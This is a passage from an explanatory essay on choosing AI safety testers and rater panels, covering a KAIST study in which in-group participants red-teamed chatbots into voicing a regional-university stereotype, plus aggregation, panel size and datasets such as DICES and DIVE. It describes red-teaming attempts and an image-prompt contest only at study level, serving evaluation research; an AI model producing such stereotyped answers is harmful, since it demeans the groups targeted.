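Kim and colleagues studied how this work affects testers who are themselves targets of the prejudice being tested. They focused on *jibangdae*, a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans assume that graduates of these universities are less able, and this prejudice affects hiring, dating and marriage. Outsiders can easily miss it because it looks like a fair judgement of merit, although family income and where applicants live affect who gets into a prestigious university.

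The researchers advertised on two online forums, warning that the study might involve offensive content. Of the 117 people who applied, they screened out seven whose questionnaire answers showed signs of trauma, and gave them information about counselling. They selected 20 people, aged 19 to 38, based partly on their past experience of the stereotype.

Each participant received $38 for one online session of two to two and a half hours. The session began with 20 minutes of training on AI bias, red teaming and how to record and judge the answers. Participants then spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot of their choice express the stereotype. They filled in psychological questionnaires before and after the task, took a break with a guided meditation, and finished with an interview and a debriefing.

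The testers made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 too ambiguous to call. Some were ambiguous because the tester had put the stereotype into the request so directly that it was unclear whether to blame the tester or the AI system for the answer. These results do not show that in-group testers find more than out-group testers, because the testers judged their own attempts and no out-group testers tried the same task.

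The participants' objections are more useful. They often marked an answer as harmful because it implicitly assumed that regional universities are inferior. For example, one chatbot wrote that school students often see graduates of top Seoul universities as "successful seniors". Participants also objected when an answer described discrimination as a fact of life and advised people to overcome it by personal effort. A rater with a list of banned insults would pass both kinds of answer.

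Many participants tried to keep their feelings out of their judgments, and classed answers that argued from data as safe even though they were unpleasant to read. Whether they should have done so is debatable. One participant accepted that an answer was factual but said that how final it sounded had left her in despair. Testers recruited for their experience may need reassurance that they are allowed to draw on it when judging answers.

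The questionnaires showed clear psychological harm. The effect sizes below compare the average change with how much the changes varied between people, and researchers usually consider 0.8 or more to be large.

| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Regard for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
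| Positive feelings | No significant change | |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | |

The fall in regard for the group was barely statistically significant. It came mainly from the questions about how others value the group and about the participant's own worth as a member. Participants' private opinion of the group did not change significantly. Several said in interviews that a chatbot's insult seemed to express society's opinion because the system had learned from so many people. One said, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me".

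Stable self-esteem is encouraging, but with 20 participants the study could have missed a modest fall. People who reported putting more effort into the task also tended to lose more self-esteem, though this comes from an exploratory analysis and may be a coincidence.

Participants also described benefits in the interviews. They spoke of feeling proud when an attack succeeded, though sometimes also hurt by what they had read. Many felt that they were no longer passive users of AI and could now protect others from it. Most were willing to do it again, and 14 of the 20 thought 45 minutes was too short. Kim and colleagues call this empowerment, but they did not measure it with a questionnaire. The training had also presented red teaming as a way to make AI safer, which may have encouraged participants to describe their work that way an hour later.

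The study had no control group, so nobody can tell how much of the distress came from insults to the participants' own group and how much from reading hostile text in general. The researchers also did not follow up with the participants, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

### When the harmed do the repairs

Some people object to this approach because it makes those who suffer from a fault help to fix it, while the company that sells the product benefits. The KAIST participants accepted this more readily than a critic might, though one participant's comment is hard to read as a recommendation. She said that the process had definitely hurt her but that "these wounds have to accumulate for AI to become more ethically robust".

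Paying testers answers part of the objection. Twitter acknowledged that people had historically done such work for free and wanted its bounty to reward them. But as AlgorithmWatch noted, five winners shared only $7,000, and a contest pays nothing to people who do the work but don't win. STAR paid everyone for their time, which also removed the incentive to rush, and its rates were at or above the local living wage. The KAIST payment comes to between $15 and $19 an hour for a task that participants rated as very demanding.

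The other answer is to protect participants, which the KAIST researchers did in several ways. They warned people twice, in the advertisement and again just before the session. Anyone could stop at any time and keep the full payment, and one participant stopped ten minutes early. Researchers with training in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress. After the break and the debriefing, participants received contact details for free counselling, available for a week.

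Even so, five of the 20 participants had reactions that worried the researchers, who recommended follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults without contesting them. Others doubted that their future would turn out well, or felt drained and ashamed. Nobody later reported lasting distress, but on average participants left the task more distressed and less confident that others thought well of their group. Kim and colleagues did not compare the safeguards, so the study cannot show which of them helped.

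These safeguards would also be hard to copy at scale. A research team can watch 20 people through one session each, but a company may have hundreds of people testing every day, and Kim and colleagues warn that repeated exposure could do far more damage. Weidinger and colleagues built rest and opt-out steps into STAR's tasks but did not report how the 225 testers felt afterwards.

Screening protects people whom the task might retraumatise, but some of them may know the harm best. A city that applied the same test before letting anyone examine the housing tool might turn away applicant B and accept people whose experience of homelessness was shorter or less violent. That is probably still the right decision, but it means that the panel's failure to report a harm is only weak evidence that the harm is absent.

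Kim and colleagues suggest changing the task as well as the care testers receive. Organisers could teach testers beforehand that chatbots confidently make unfounded claims, which might make the insults seem less like society's judgement. They could also count good answers as successes. In the study only harmful answers counted, and several participants felt relieved when the chatbot refused, then disappointed that they had failed. Participants also complained that the chatbots discriminated in many ways but objected in only a few stock phrases, so recording good answers would give developers examples to build on.

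Organisers could also ask affected people which harms to look for and let others write the attacks. STAR found no significant advantage for in-group testers in making the attacks, at least when everyone knew what to look for. Dividing the jobs this way might help people like one KAIST participant, who felt ashamed of having to press a chatbot to call people like him inferior, even though all his attempts failed and he saw none of the abuse he was trying to obtain. In-group raters would still have to read some harmful answers, but they would not have to draw on their own humiliations to produce them.

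For case H-07, the city has already done something like this, because the refuge worker wrote the case and an analyst ran it. Applicant B did not have to describe her partner's violence to anyone. But the worker can only pass on what her clients have told her, and B may want to speak for herself. If the city kept B out to protect her, it would be deciding for her which risks she may take.

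## The case for a sample that represents the public

The refuge worker who wrote case H-07 found a fault in the housing tool, but she can't tell the city how many residents would agree that it is a fault. People who favour a representative sample want tests to measure that agreement. For example, a test of applicant B's rank might show that 62% of residents would put B ahead of A, 24% would keep A ahead, and 14% couldn't decide.

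Supporters of first-hand testers want to discover faults, and one observant person may be enough to do that. Measuring public opinion takes many raters, however, and the organisers must choose them without favouring any view. They must also keep the minority's verdicts, which most rating studies discard.

### Disagreement as information

Organisations that collect ratings usually combine them by majority vote or averaging and treat the result as the right answer, so a rater who disagrees counts as a source of error. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, cite research in which practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise. They trace part of the confusion to two meanings of "bias". A rater whose scores are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but she isn't necessarily prejudiced. If she knows more than the other raters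 about the people concerned, the average may reflect their prejudice rather than hers.

Perspectivism is the position that such differences carry information. In *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021) argue that raters can classify the same thing differently without any of them being wrong, even in fields with a reputation for objectivity. They cite a study of ovarian cancer slides in which agreement on the grading was only 0.25 out of a possible 1. They distinguish a weak form of perspectivism, in which developers collect many ratings and then reduce them to one label, from a strong form, in which developers keep all the ratings when they train and test a system. Reporting how the public divides over applicant B requires the strong form.

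Some disagreement among raters is error. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) separates disagreement that a better design would remove from disagreement that reflects who the raters are, and notes that one item often produces both. If half the panel mistakenly thinks that B's car is parked in her sister's heated garage, the organisers should rewrite the case. Careless raters are a harder problem, because the usual way to catch them is to look for people who disagree with everyone else, which also catches sincere dissenters. Fleisig and colleagues suggest checks that avoid this, such as asking a rater the same question twice or including a few items on which nobody could reasonably disagree.

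### How large a panel has to be

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the public and the organisers draw a panel at random. Each seat has a 90% chance of going to someone outside the group, so the probability that a panel of *n* people includes no one from the group is 0.9ⁿ.

| Panel size | Chance that the group is absent |
|---|---|
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 30 | 4% |

According to *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), each item usually has three to five raters. Most panels of that size would therefore include nobody from the group.

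Including members of a group on the panel is also much easier than measuring what the group thinks. If three people on a panel of 30 object to a ranking, the share of the public that would object could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Estimating a 10% share to within two percentage points takes about 1,000 people. These figures assume a random sample, which the popular websites for hiring raters don't provide. Fleisig and colleagues note that US workers on one of them, Mechanical Turk, are disproportionately young and white.

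### How a majority vote hides a consistent minority

A larger panel is more likely to include members of a minority, but this does not help them if the organisers then take a majority vote. In a panel of five, members of a group that makes up 10% of the public hold three or more seats slightly less than 1% of the time. In a panel of 30, they almost never hold a majority.

Imagine that 30 people, three of them wheelchair users, judge 100 replies from a city's chatbot. Eight replies recommend flats without mentioning the steps at the entrance. The three wheelchair users mark all eight as unacceptable, but the other 27 raters see nothing wrong with them, so the chatbot passes all 100 tests by majority vote.

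One remedy is to report the share of raters who objected to each reply, which here would be 10% for all eight. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a literature review, describes a shift from single labels towards distributions of labels like these. However, shares don't show whether the same people objected each time. Suppose that eight other replies also drew three objections each, but from different people every time, because someone misread a sentence or clicked the wrong button. The shares would be identical for all sixteen replies. To tell the two sets apart, the organisers need disaggregated ratings, which are kept separately for each rater and not merged into one label. These would show the same three people objecting to all eight of the original replies. If three of the 30 raters objected to each reply at random, the chance that the same three would object to the next one would be 1 in 4,060.

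In real datasets, the majority label represents some raters badly. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, compared individual raters with the majority in three collections of labelled text. Of the 82 people who judged whether comments expressed disgust, 27 had an agreement below 0.3 with the majority label. So did more than 450 of the 1,481 people who judged whether texts were positive or negative. These figures probably understate the problem, since each rater's own vote helped to form the majority, and the disgust dataset had fewer than four ratings per comment on average. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that some of these raters may have been careless or misunderstood the task. But they also found that the majority label matched the judgements of some racial groups better than others, which carelessness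 alone would not easily explain.

Prabhakaran and colleagues want organisations to publish each person's ratings, along with the raters' backgrounds where they can do so responsibly. That condition matters for small panels. If the city published the ratings of three wheelchair users with their ages and districts, a neighbour could work out who said what.

### Many cases or many raters

A representative panel is expensive because every case needs many raters, and the organisers pay for each rating. With 1,000 ratings, they could show 1,000 chatbot replies to one person each, 200 to five people each, or 10 to 100 people each. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, compare this choice between more replies and more raters to reviewing a restaurant. A thousand diners who each try one meal show how good the restaurant is overall, while 20 diners who all try the same 50 meals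 reveal more about particular dishes.

Pandita and colleagues (2026) used simulations to work out which split gives the most reliable comparison between two systems. They started from real ratings and simulated two systems that imitate human raters. System A drew its verdicts from the same pool of people as the human standard. System B did too, but the researchers then changed some of its verdicts at random (30% in the main comparison), which made it worse than System A. They then asked how many ratings a statistical test needs to detect this difference. They used the common threshold of *p* < 0.05, which means that a gap this large would appear less than one time in 20 if the two systems were equally good.

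They built each simulated test by resampling, which means drawing repeatedly from the existing data so that the same case or rater can come up more than once. They resampled in three ways.

- **Whole raters.** Draw some cases and one set of raters, and use those raters' verdicts on all the cases. A harsh rater then stays harsh throughout.
- **Separate raters for each case.** Draw some cases, then draw raters afresh for each one from the people who judged it. This ignores the fact that one person judged many cases.
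- **Batches.** Draw groups of cases that the same people judged, then draw cases and raters within each group. This suits crowdsourced data, where a worker typically gets a batch of 20 comments.

Treating every rating as independent when each person rates many replies makes the results look more certain than they are. If 20 people each judge the same 50 replies, the organisers have 1,000 ratings but only 20 people's opinions. A rater who finds every reply rude contributes 50 objections, which the analysis counts as if they came from 50 people. A second study with 20 other raters could easily give a different result.

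Pandita and colleagues measured the size of this effect in simulations. They used 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety, with a budget of 5,000 ratings and 40 raters per conversation. Comparing majority verdicts gave *p* = 0.019 when they drew separate raters for each conversation, and 0.045, just under the significance threshold, when they kept each rater's ratings together. On a collection of social media comments, the same comparison needed 500 ratings with separate raters and 2,500 with batches.

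The table gives the results for the conversations with raters kept whole. The budget is the smallest tried that reached the threshold, and the number of raters is the one that gave the clearest result at that budget.

| Measure | What it compares | Ratings | Raters per conversation | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The most common verdict on each conversation | 5,000 | 40 | 125 |
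| Mean absolute error | The share of raters choosing each verdict | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Wins | Which system is closer to those shares on more conversations | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | The same shares, by another formula | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | The same shares, by a third formula | 2,500 | 100 | 25 |

Measures that use the whole distribution of ratings needed fewer ratings than accuracy did, because a majority vote discards information. If approval falls from 90% to 55%, the majority verdict stays the same, but the distribution clearly changes. When only 20% of system B's verdicts were altered, mean absolute error reached the threshold with 2,500 ratings, while accuracy did not reach it even with 50,000. The researchers tried no more than 100 raters per conversation, so the best number of raters for the distribution measures may be higher.

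A small *K* was enough in some cases. For accuracy on the social media comments, one rater per comment worked best, with 2,500 ratings in the batch scheme. But this may partly reflect how few people had rated each comment, because resampling five people's ratings cannot show what a hundred people would have thought. When Pandita and colleagues cut the conversation data down to five raters, its results began to resemble those for the comments.

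Other studies also favour more cases when the aim is a single label or a ranking. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating every document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice, but it had only three ratings per item and could not test large panels. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) treated all ratings as independent and found that one rater per conversation was best for accuracy on the same 350 conversations, with a budget of only 1,000 ratings. The later study arrived at 5,000 ratings and 40 raters both when it kept each rater's ratings together and when it drew separate raters for each conversation, so keeping ratings together is not the only reason for its estimate. The later study also resampled real ratings, while the earlier one drew ratings from a fitted formula, and this may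 explain much of the difference.

Three to five raters per case are therefore too few to show how the public divides, and dozens are a safer minimum. On a fixed budget, however, more raters per case means fewer cases, so the panel may miss some faults. The simulations scattered system B's errors at random, so almost any ten conversations would contain some. Real faults tend to cluster in particular situations, such as when an applicant has no county records. If a fault affects one case in 50, a random set of ten cases will miss it 82% of the time, while a set of 125 will miss it only 8% of the time. A representative panel with a small budget therefore depends on someone like the refuge worker to choose the cases it judges.

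### When the majority is prejudiced

Even a perfect measurement of public opinion can give the city a bad standard. Suppose 70% of a well-drawn sample thinks anyone with a jail booking belongs at the bottom of the housing list. Applicant A has one, so a tool would fail the test if it ranked him 11th and pass if it ranked him last. The applicants, who have the most at stake, would have little chance to object. If the city has 200,000 residents, the 400 applicants are 0.2% of them, and a random panel of 30 would include no applicants 94% of the time.

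This objection applies most directly to researchers who want machines to make ethical decisions by voting. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) modelled the preferences of 1.3 million people from their choices in the Moral Machine experiment, then combined those preferences to decide whom a car should spare in a new dilemma.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, worked out what happens to a minority when such a system averages people's preferences. Each person's preferences are a list of weights, one for each feature of an outcome, such as the number of deaths or the ages of the victims. The weights can be drawn as an arrow, and the system averages everyone's arrows and follows the result. In the simplest case, there are two groups and everyone within a group agrees. If α is the minority's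 share of the population, the combined arrow is

θ_C = α θ_D + (1 − α) θ_A,

where θ_D is the minority's arrow and θ_A the majority's. Only its direction matters.

By this formula, a minority of 10% wins less than 10% of the disputed cases, and its share falls as the two groups disagree more. If the groups agree on half of all cases, the minority wins about 7% of the disputes. If they agree on only one case in six, it wins about 2%. The arrows then point in nearly opposite directions, so adding the minority's arrow mostly shortens the majority's and hardly turns it.

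Those figures apply if everyone answers honestly. A majority that knows how the minority will answer can exaggerate its position until the average matches what it wants. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the two groups reach a stable state, in which neither gains by changing its answers. The proof relies on a very simple model, but they argue that the basic problem would remain if opinions varied within each group.

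Averaging still treats a minority better than a vote on each case, where a united majority of 90% wins everything even if everyone is honest. Taking the median of each weight also lets that majority win everything in this model, although it removes the incentive to lie. Following the preferences of one person chosen at random would give the minority its exact share and remove the incentive to lie, but few people would accept a lottery for decisions about who lives.

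The way a question is put to the public can also create a majority. The Moral Machine made people choose between two outcomes, and its organisers concluded that people want cars to take age, gender and status into account. A published reply, *Life and death decisions*, points out that this conclusion contradicts well-documented preferences for treating people equally. People who endorse the same word may also disagree about what it means. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho, 2026) found conflicting definitions of truthfulness behind an apparent consensus.

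Social choice theory studies how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that the theory's procedures cannot settle whose views count, how to measure them or how to combine them. Designers therefore make a moral decision when they choose a rule, as *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also concludes.

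### Distributions, rights and weights

Supporters of representative samples can reply that measuring opinion does not oblige anyone to follow it. If 70% of residents want A at the bottom of the list and nearly everyone who has been homeless disagrees, the city needs to know both facts. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends publishing how far evaluators agree and why they differ, rather than averaging their answers to unresolved questions. This reply is the easiest to accept, but a city official who reads the results must still decide where the tool puts A.

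Another reply sets limits that no vote can override. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* argues that neither surveys nor weighted voting can justify curtailing fundamental rights. The city could first test whether changing an applicant's race or disability lowers their rank, and fail the tool if it does, whatever the public thinks. The panel would judge only the remaining questions, such as whether three years in a shelter outweigh three weeks in a car. This brings back part of the case for fixed rules, along with the question of who writes them. It would also protect A only if someone added jail bookings to the list of protected traits.

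Organisers can also give affected people more weight, but that is a separate decision from recruiting more of them. If half of a panel of 100 comes from the housing queue, the city learns much more precisely what applicants think, and it can still reduce their verdicts to 0.2% of the total weight when it estimates public opinion. Keeping their influence at half needs a moral reason, for example that applicants bear the consequences. However, *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), which models each rater separately to preserve minority views, warns that weights chosen to predict the majority label better could marginalise minorities more than a simple vote does.

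*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes software that shows the weight given to each group as a number of seats on a jury. The software learns from existing ratings how each rater would judge a new comment. An organiser then sets the make-up of a jury of 12, for example six women and six men from four ethnic groups. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's verdict, averages the verdicts within each jury, and reports the median of those averages.

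The jury's composition can change with the case. For the housing tool, six seats might always go to members of the public. The other six might go to people who have fled violence when the case is like B's, and to people who have been in jail when it is like A's. The software can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict. If swapping one juror is enough, the city knows that the result depends heavily on whom it picked.

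Gordon and colleagues asked moderators of online communities to design juries to judge whether comments were toxic. The share of non-White jurors in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times the share among the dataset's original raters. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from those of a standard program on about 14% of comments, which tended to be the ones the original raters disagreed on most. The choice of jurors may not explain all of this difference, because the standard program was a different model and predicted ratings less accurately. Comparing two juries within the same software would have isolated the effect of the choice of jurors.

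The jurors are also only predictions of how individual raters would score. On a scale from 0 to 4, the software's predictions were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for the standard program. The simulated jurors do not talk to each other, so none of them can persuade the rest that they have overlooked something. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), which examined decisions about who should receive a donated kidney, found that discussion reveals parts of people's moral reasoning that surveys often miss. It suggests combining such discussions with citizens' assemblies. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026) keeps the software but proposes using the raters' reasons and explicit ethical constraints to combine moral judgements, instead of a majority vote.

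A jury chosen openly can still be as prejudiced as a hidden majority. Gordon and colleagues say that an organiser who selects racist jurors will get a racist system. They propose publishing the jury's composition and letting outsiders try other juries, so that people can object to the choice of jurors much as lawyers can in a US court. If the city announced a jury of 12 homeowners, applicant B could object before the jury ruled on her case, but someone would still need the authority to change it. They also warn that organisations may use juries to avoid blame, and insist that whoever deploys the system remains responsible for its decisions.

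## Whether different groups of testers reach different verdicts

It would hardly matter whom an organisation recruited if testers of every background gave the same verdicts. People who favour first-hand testers or representative samples assume that verdicts vary, at least for some harms. Defenders of fixed rules can accept that opinions differ, but they expect clear rules and training to keep most of those opinions out of the ratings. Researchers have tested whether verdicts vary, mainly by comparing demographic groups of paid raters. These comparisons cannot show whether people in different roles, such as housing officers and applicants, would disagree.

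### From DICES to DIVE

DICES, a Google dataset of rated chatbot conversations, was an early attempt to make these comparisons reliable. In the conversations, people tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, and kept the ratings from the 104 who seemed careful. Raters in the United States and India judged a second set of 990 conversations. Pandita and colleagues later used the ratings from the first set to simulate panels of different sizes.

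Aroyo and colleagues treat age, gender and ethnicity as stand-ins for experiences that are hard to measure directly. They found that the group whose members agreed most with each other depended on how agreement was measured. Latine raters agreed most on a measure that corrects for chance, but White raters agreed most when the measure was the share of raters who chose the most popular answer. A group that calls nearly everything safe can score high on the second measure even if its members disagree about which few cases are unsafe.

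DICES covered only text. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, built a successor called DIVE from 1,000 pairs of a prompt and the image an AI system generated from it. The pairs came from a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful images. Of the 1,000 pairs, 450 concern bias, 300 sexual content and 250 violence. One bias prompt asks for "a group of typical scientists".

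The 637 raters fell into 30 groups of similar size, defined by two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs, and each pair received about 32 ratings. Raters scored from 0 to 4 how harmful they found the image and how harmful they thought other people would find it. They could also answer "unsure". The image stayed hidden until they chose to look at it.

### Agreement inside and outside a group

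Inter-rater agreement measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

The group association index is the agreement among a group's members divided by the agreement between members and outsiders. An index above 1 means members agree with each other more than with outsiders.

Suppose raters mark 100 images as harmful or harmless, and two people would disagree on 40 of them by chance alone. Two members of the same group disagree on 30, so their agreement is 1 − 30/40 = 0.25. A member and an outsider disagree on 32, so their agreement is 1 − 32/40 = 0.20. The index is 0.25 ÷ 0.20 = 1.25, although the two disagreement counts differ by only two images in 100. When agreement is low both within and between groups, small differences like this one produce large ratios.

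Agreement in DIVE is low, at 0.24 across all raters. The table shows some of the groups, with the index calculated from unrounded figures.

| Group | Agreement among members | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black raters aged 18–27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Black raters aged 28–43 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| Black raters aged 44 and over | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.06 |
| All Black raters | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
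| White women | 0.29 | 0.26 | 1.14 |
| All women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Latinx raters aged 44 and over | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

Rastogi and colleagues conclude that groups defined by two traits are more cohesive than groups defined by one. The evidence is good for Black raters under 44, and an analysis by ethnicity alone would understate how much they agree. But the researchers calculated the index for 41 groups defined by one or two traits, and only three results remained significant after correction for multiple tests, those for all Black raters and for the two younger Black groups. Older Latinx raters and older East Asian raters each agreed more with outsiders than among themselves. Even in the most cohesive group, agreement was only 0.33, so two young Black raters would often disagree about an image.

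### How far the verdicts differed

Black raters gave higher harm scores than White raters, and women gave higher scores than men. The next table gives the probability that a rating from the first group is higher than one from the second, when the two are matched on the raters' other traits and the topic of the image. A tie counts as half, and a value of 0.5 would mean no difference.

| Comparison | Average harm to self | Probability | Average harm to others | Probability |
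|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and White raters | 1.20 and 0.77 | 0.57 | 1.35 and 1.15 | 0.53 |
| Women and men | 1.08 and 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.33 and 1.24 | 0.52 |
| Ages 18–27 and 44 and over | 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.503 | 1.28 and 1.27 | 0.502 |

The gaps between groups are modest, and for age they are negligible. They also shrink when raters are asked about other people's reactions rather than their own. Raters seem to share some idea of what offends the public but differ more over what offends them personally. An organisation that asks only about harm to others will therefore get more consistent verdicts, but it will lose some of the information it recruited a diverse panel to get.

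The raters' reasons differed less than their scores. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), an earlier report on the same data, used a language model to summarise comments by Black, East Asian and White women. All three groups raised similar concerns, though White women more often mentioned stereotypes about nationalities and jobs, and often justified their scores by citing harm to others. Only 8.4% of ratings came with a comment, so raters who commented less may have had other reasons.

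Most real tests use a handful of raters per case, so Rastogi and colleagues also simulated small panels. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and noted whether one panel's average crossed the threshold for "unsafe" while the other's did not. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images where this happened in at least half of the draws. South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 bias images that the other raters passed, about 5–6% of all bias images. White raters passed 17 that the others flagged.

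For a company that generates millions of images, 5% could mean many missed harms. But the 100 repetitions make the count look more certain than it is. Each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image, so repeated draws of five mostly return the same people. Six other raters from the same group might have flagged different images. Comparing randomly formed groups of the same size would show how many such cases arise by chance.

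### What policy raters and software passed

The contest's organisers had already asked five policy raters to judge each image. Rastogi and colleagues compared the raters' majority verdicts with the verdicts of LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, two programs that detect unsafe images.

| Type of image | Number of pairs | Passed by policy raters and both programs | Flagged by policy raters and both programs |
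|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 | 16 |
| Sexual | 300 | 115 | 51 |
| Violent | 250 | 87 | 21 |

The policy raters and both programs passed 68% of the bias images, compared with 38% of the sexual ones and 35% of the violent ones. Judged against the diverse panel's most common score for each image, the policy raters and both programs missed a large share of the harmful bias images. Policy raters and LlavaGuard did better on sexual and violent images, while ShieldGemma did better only on sexual ones.

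A miss here means that the policy raters disagreed with the panel, though they may have applied their rules correctly. The panel's standard was also strict, because the researchers used the higher of each person's two harm scores. The result is still useful to the people who write the rules, since it points to a kind of harm the rules may not cover.

Trained raters can be more lenient or stricter than the public. According to the 2024 report, about 25% of DIVE's images were passed by most policy raters but judged unsafe by the diverse panel. In DICES, the experts called more conversations unsafe than the panel did. Which group is stricter may depend on the rules, the medium or the choice of cases.

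### What weakens the inference from DIVE

The researchers chose images that earlier raters had disagreed about. In the original contest, the person who submitted the image and all five policy raters had agreed that 44% of the pairs were unsafe. Such cases make up only 5.5% of DIVE. Leaving most of them out was a sensible way to study disagreement, but it lowers agreement and raises the policy raters' miss rate, because these were harms the policy raters had all caught. The 0.24 and the miss rates therefore can't be assumed to hold for ordinary images.

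Rastogi and colleagues also had no demographic information about the policy raters. If most of those raters came from one country or one ethnic group, their background could explain part of the gap that seems to come from their training.

Black people also appear disproportionately often in the prompts that mention ethnicity, and the prompts refer to women and girls nearly twice as often as to men and boys. Black raters and women may have given higher scores partly because more of the images showed people like them. The researchers controlled for the topic of each image, but that does not rule this explanation out. The explanation would fit STAR, where in-group raters flagged more hate speech than outsiders did, and it would support matching raters to particular harms more than the idea that some groups are stricter in general.

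The categories are also rough. "East Asian" included people who described themselves as Middle Eastern, and "South Asian" included Southeast Asians, so low cohesion in those groups may just reflect the mixture. All the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, and all had volunteered for studies with harmful content. People who find such images most upsetting probably did not volunteer, which could make the differences between groups look smaller than they are.

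### Predicting one person's verdict

Differences between individuals are much larger than the average differences between groups. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed DIVE, the larger part of DICES and six other datasets. For datasets with graded scores, their basic model treats each rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + the rater's harshness + the item's severity + a remainder.

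The researchers then added age, gender and, where available, ethnicity to their analysis. These traits explained 8.9% of the variation in raters' harshness in DIVE and about 5% on average across the eight datasets.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict how a particular person would rate a particular text. They used 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people from five datasets, including the 350 conversations in DICES. Some versions of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's age, gender, race and education, a number identifying the rater, or both.

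For people whose earlier ratings were in the training data, demographic information improved the model's predictions of their verdicts on new texts. Each person's identifying number improved the predictions much more, and adding demographic information to the number gave no further improvement. For people whose ratings were not in the training data, demographic information barely helped.

The researchers found the reason by comparing raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data with raters who shared a profile with others. Demographics helped the model predict ratings by people with unique profiles, but made no consistent difference for the rest. If a dataset contains only one Asian woman aged 60 to 69 with a graduate degree, her profile identifies her. The model had learned how certain individuals rate, and little about their groups.

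This is compatible with DIVE. If a Black rater gives the higher score 57 times in 100, ethnicity predicts which of two people will object more only slightly better than a coin toss. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, which derived safety rules from the majority verdicts of each demographic group in DICES, also warns that an individual's values cannot be inferred from group patterns.

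In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reached a similar result with a different method. They analysed four collections of hateful or offensive language with a model that gave each rater and each text its own average. In the two they could analyse in full, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself. An earlier analysis of one of these two had found such effects, but Maurer and colleagues suspect that they disappear once a model accounts for differences between individual raters. Their method shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have hidden some weak ones.

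That collection, POPQUORN, shows how easily a group difference can appear in one analysis and nearly disappear in another. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) found that men gave higher scores than women in a sample of 1,000 of POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, the reverse of the DIVE result. Its significance test treated every rating as independent, although only 262 people had produced all of the collection's offensiveness ratings. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) used nearly all the ratings and found almost no difference between men and women.

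### Cases that split groups

Groups can disagree even when average effects are weak, because two groups can be equally harsh overall and still object to different things. Maurer and colleagues found more effects of this kind. In POPQUORN, hateful words changed the verdicts of older raters more than those of younger ones. In another dataset, women tended to give higher scores to texts containing slurs about prostitution. The effect of age also depended on politics. Among conservatives, older raters gave lower hate speech scores than younger ones, while among liberals older raters gave higher scores.

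Some of these patterns are probably due to chance. When Maurer and colleagues split the raters of one dataset into two similar halves, only about half of the effects appeared in both. In another dataset, Hindu raters seemed unusually tolerant of texts with misspellings and slang, but they happened to receive more of those texts. Raters' individual attitudes were often more informative. In one dataset, raters who cared strongly about protecting others from harm gave different ratings from other raters in both halves.

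Saakyan and colleagues estimated how often only one cultural group would object to an item. They sorted countries into four groups using two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion survey. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. The researchers called an item culturally sensitive if a majority in exactly one group would probably consider it unsafe.

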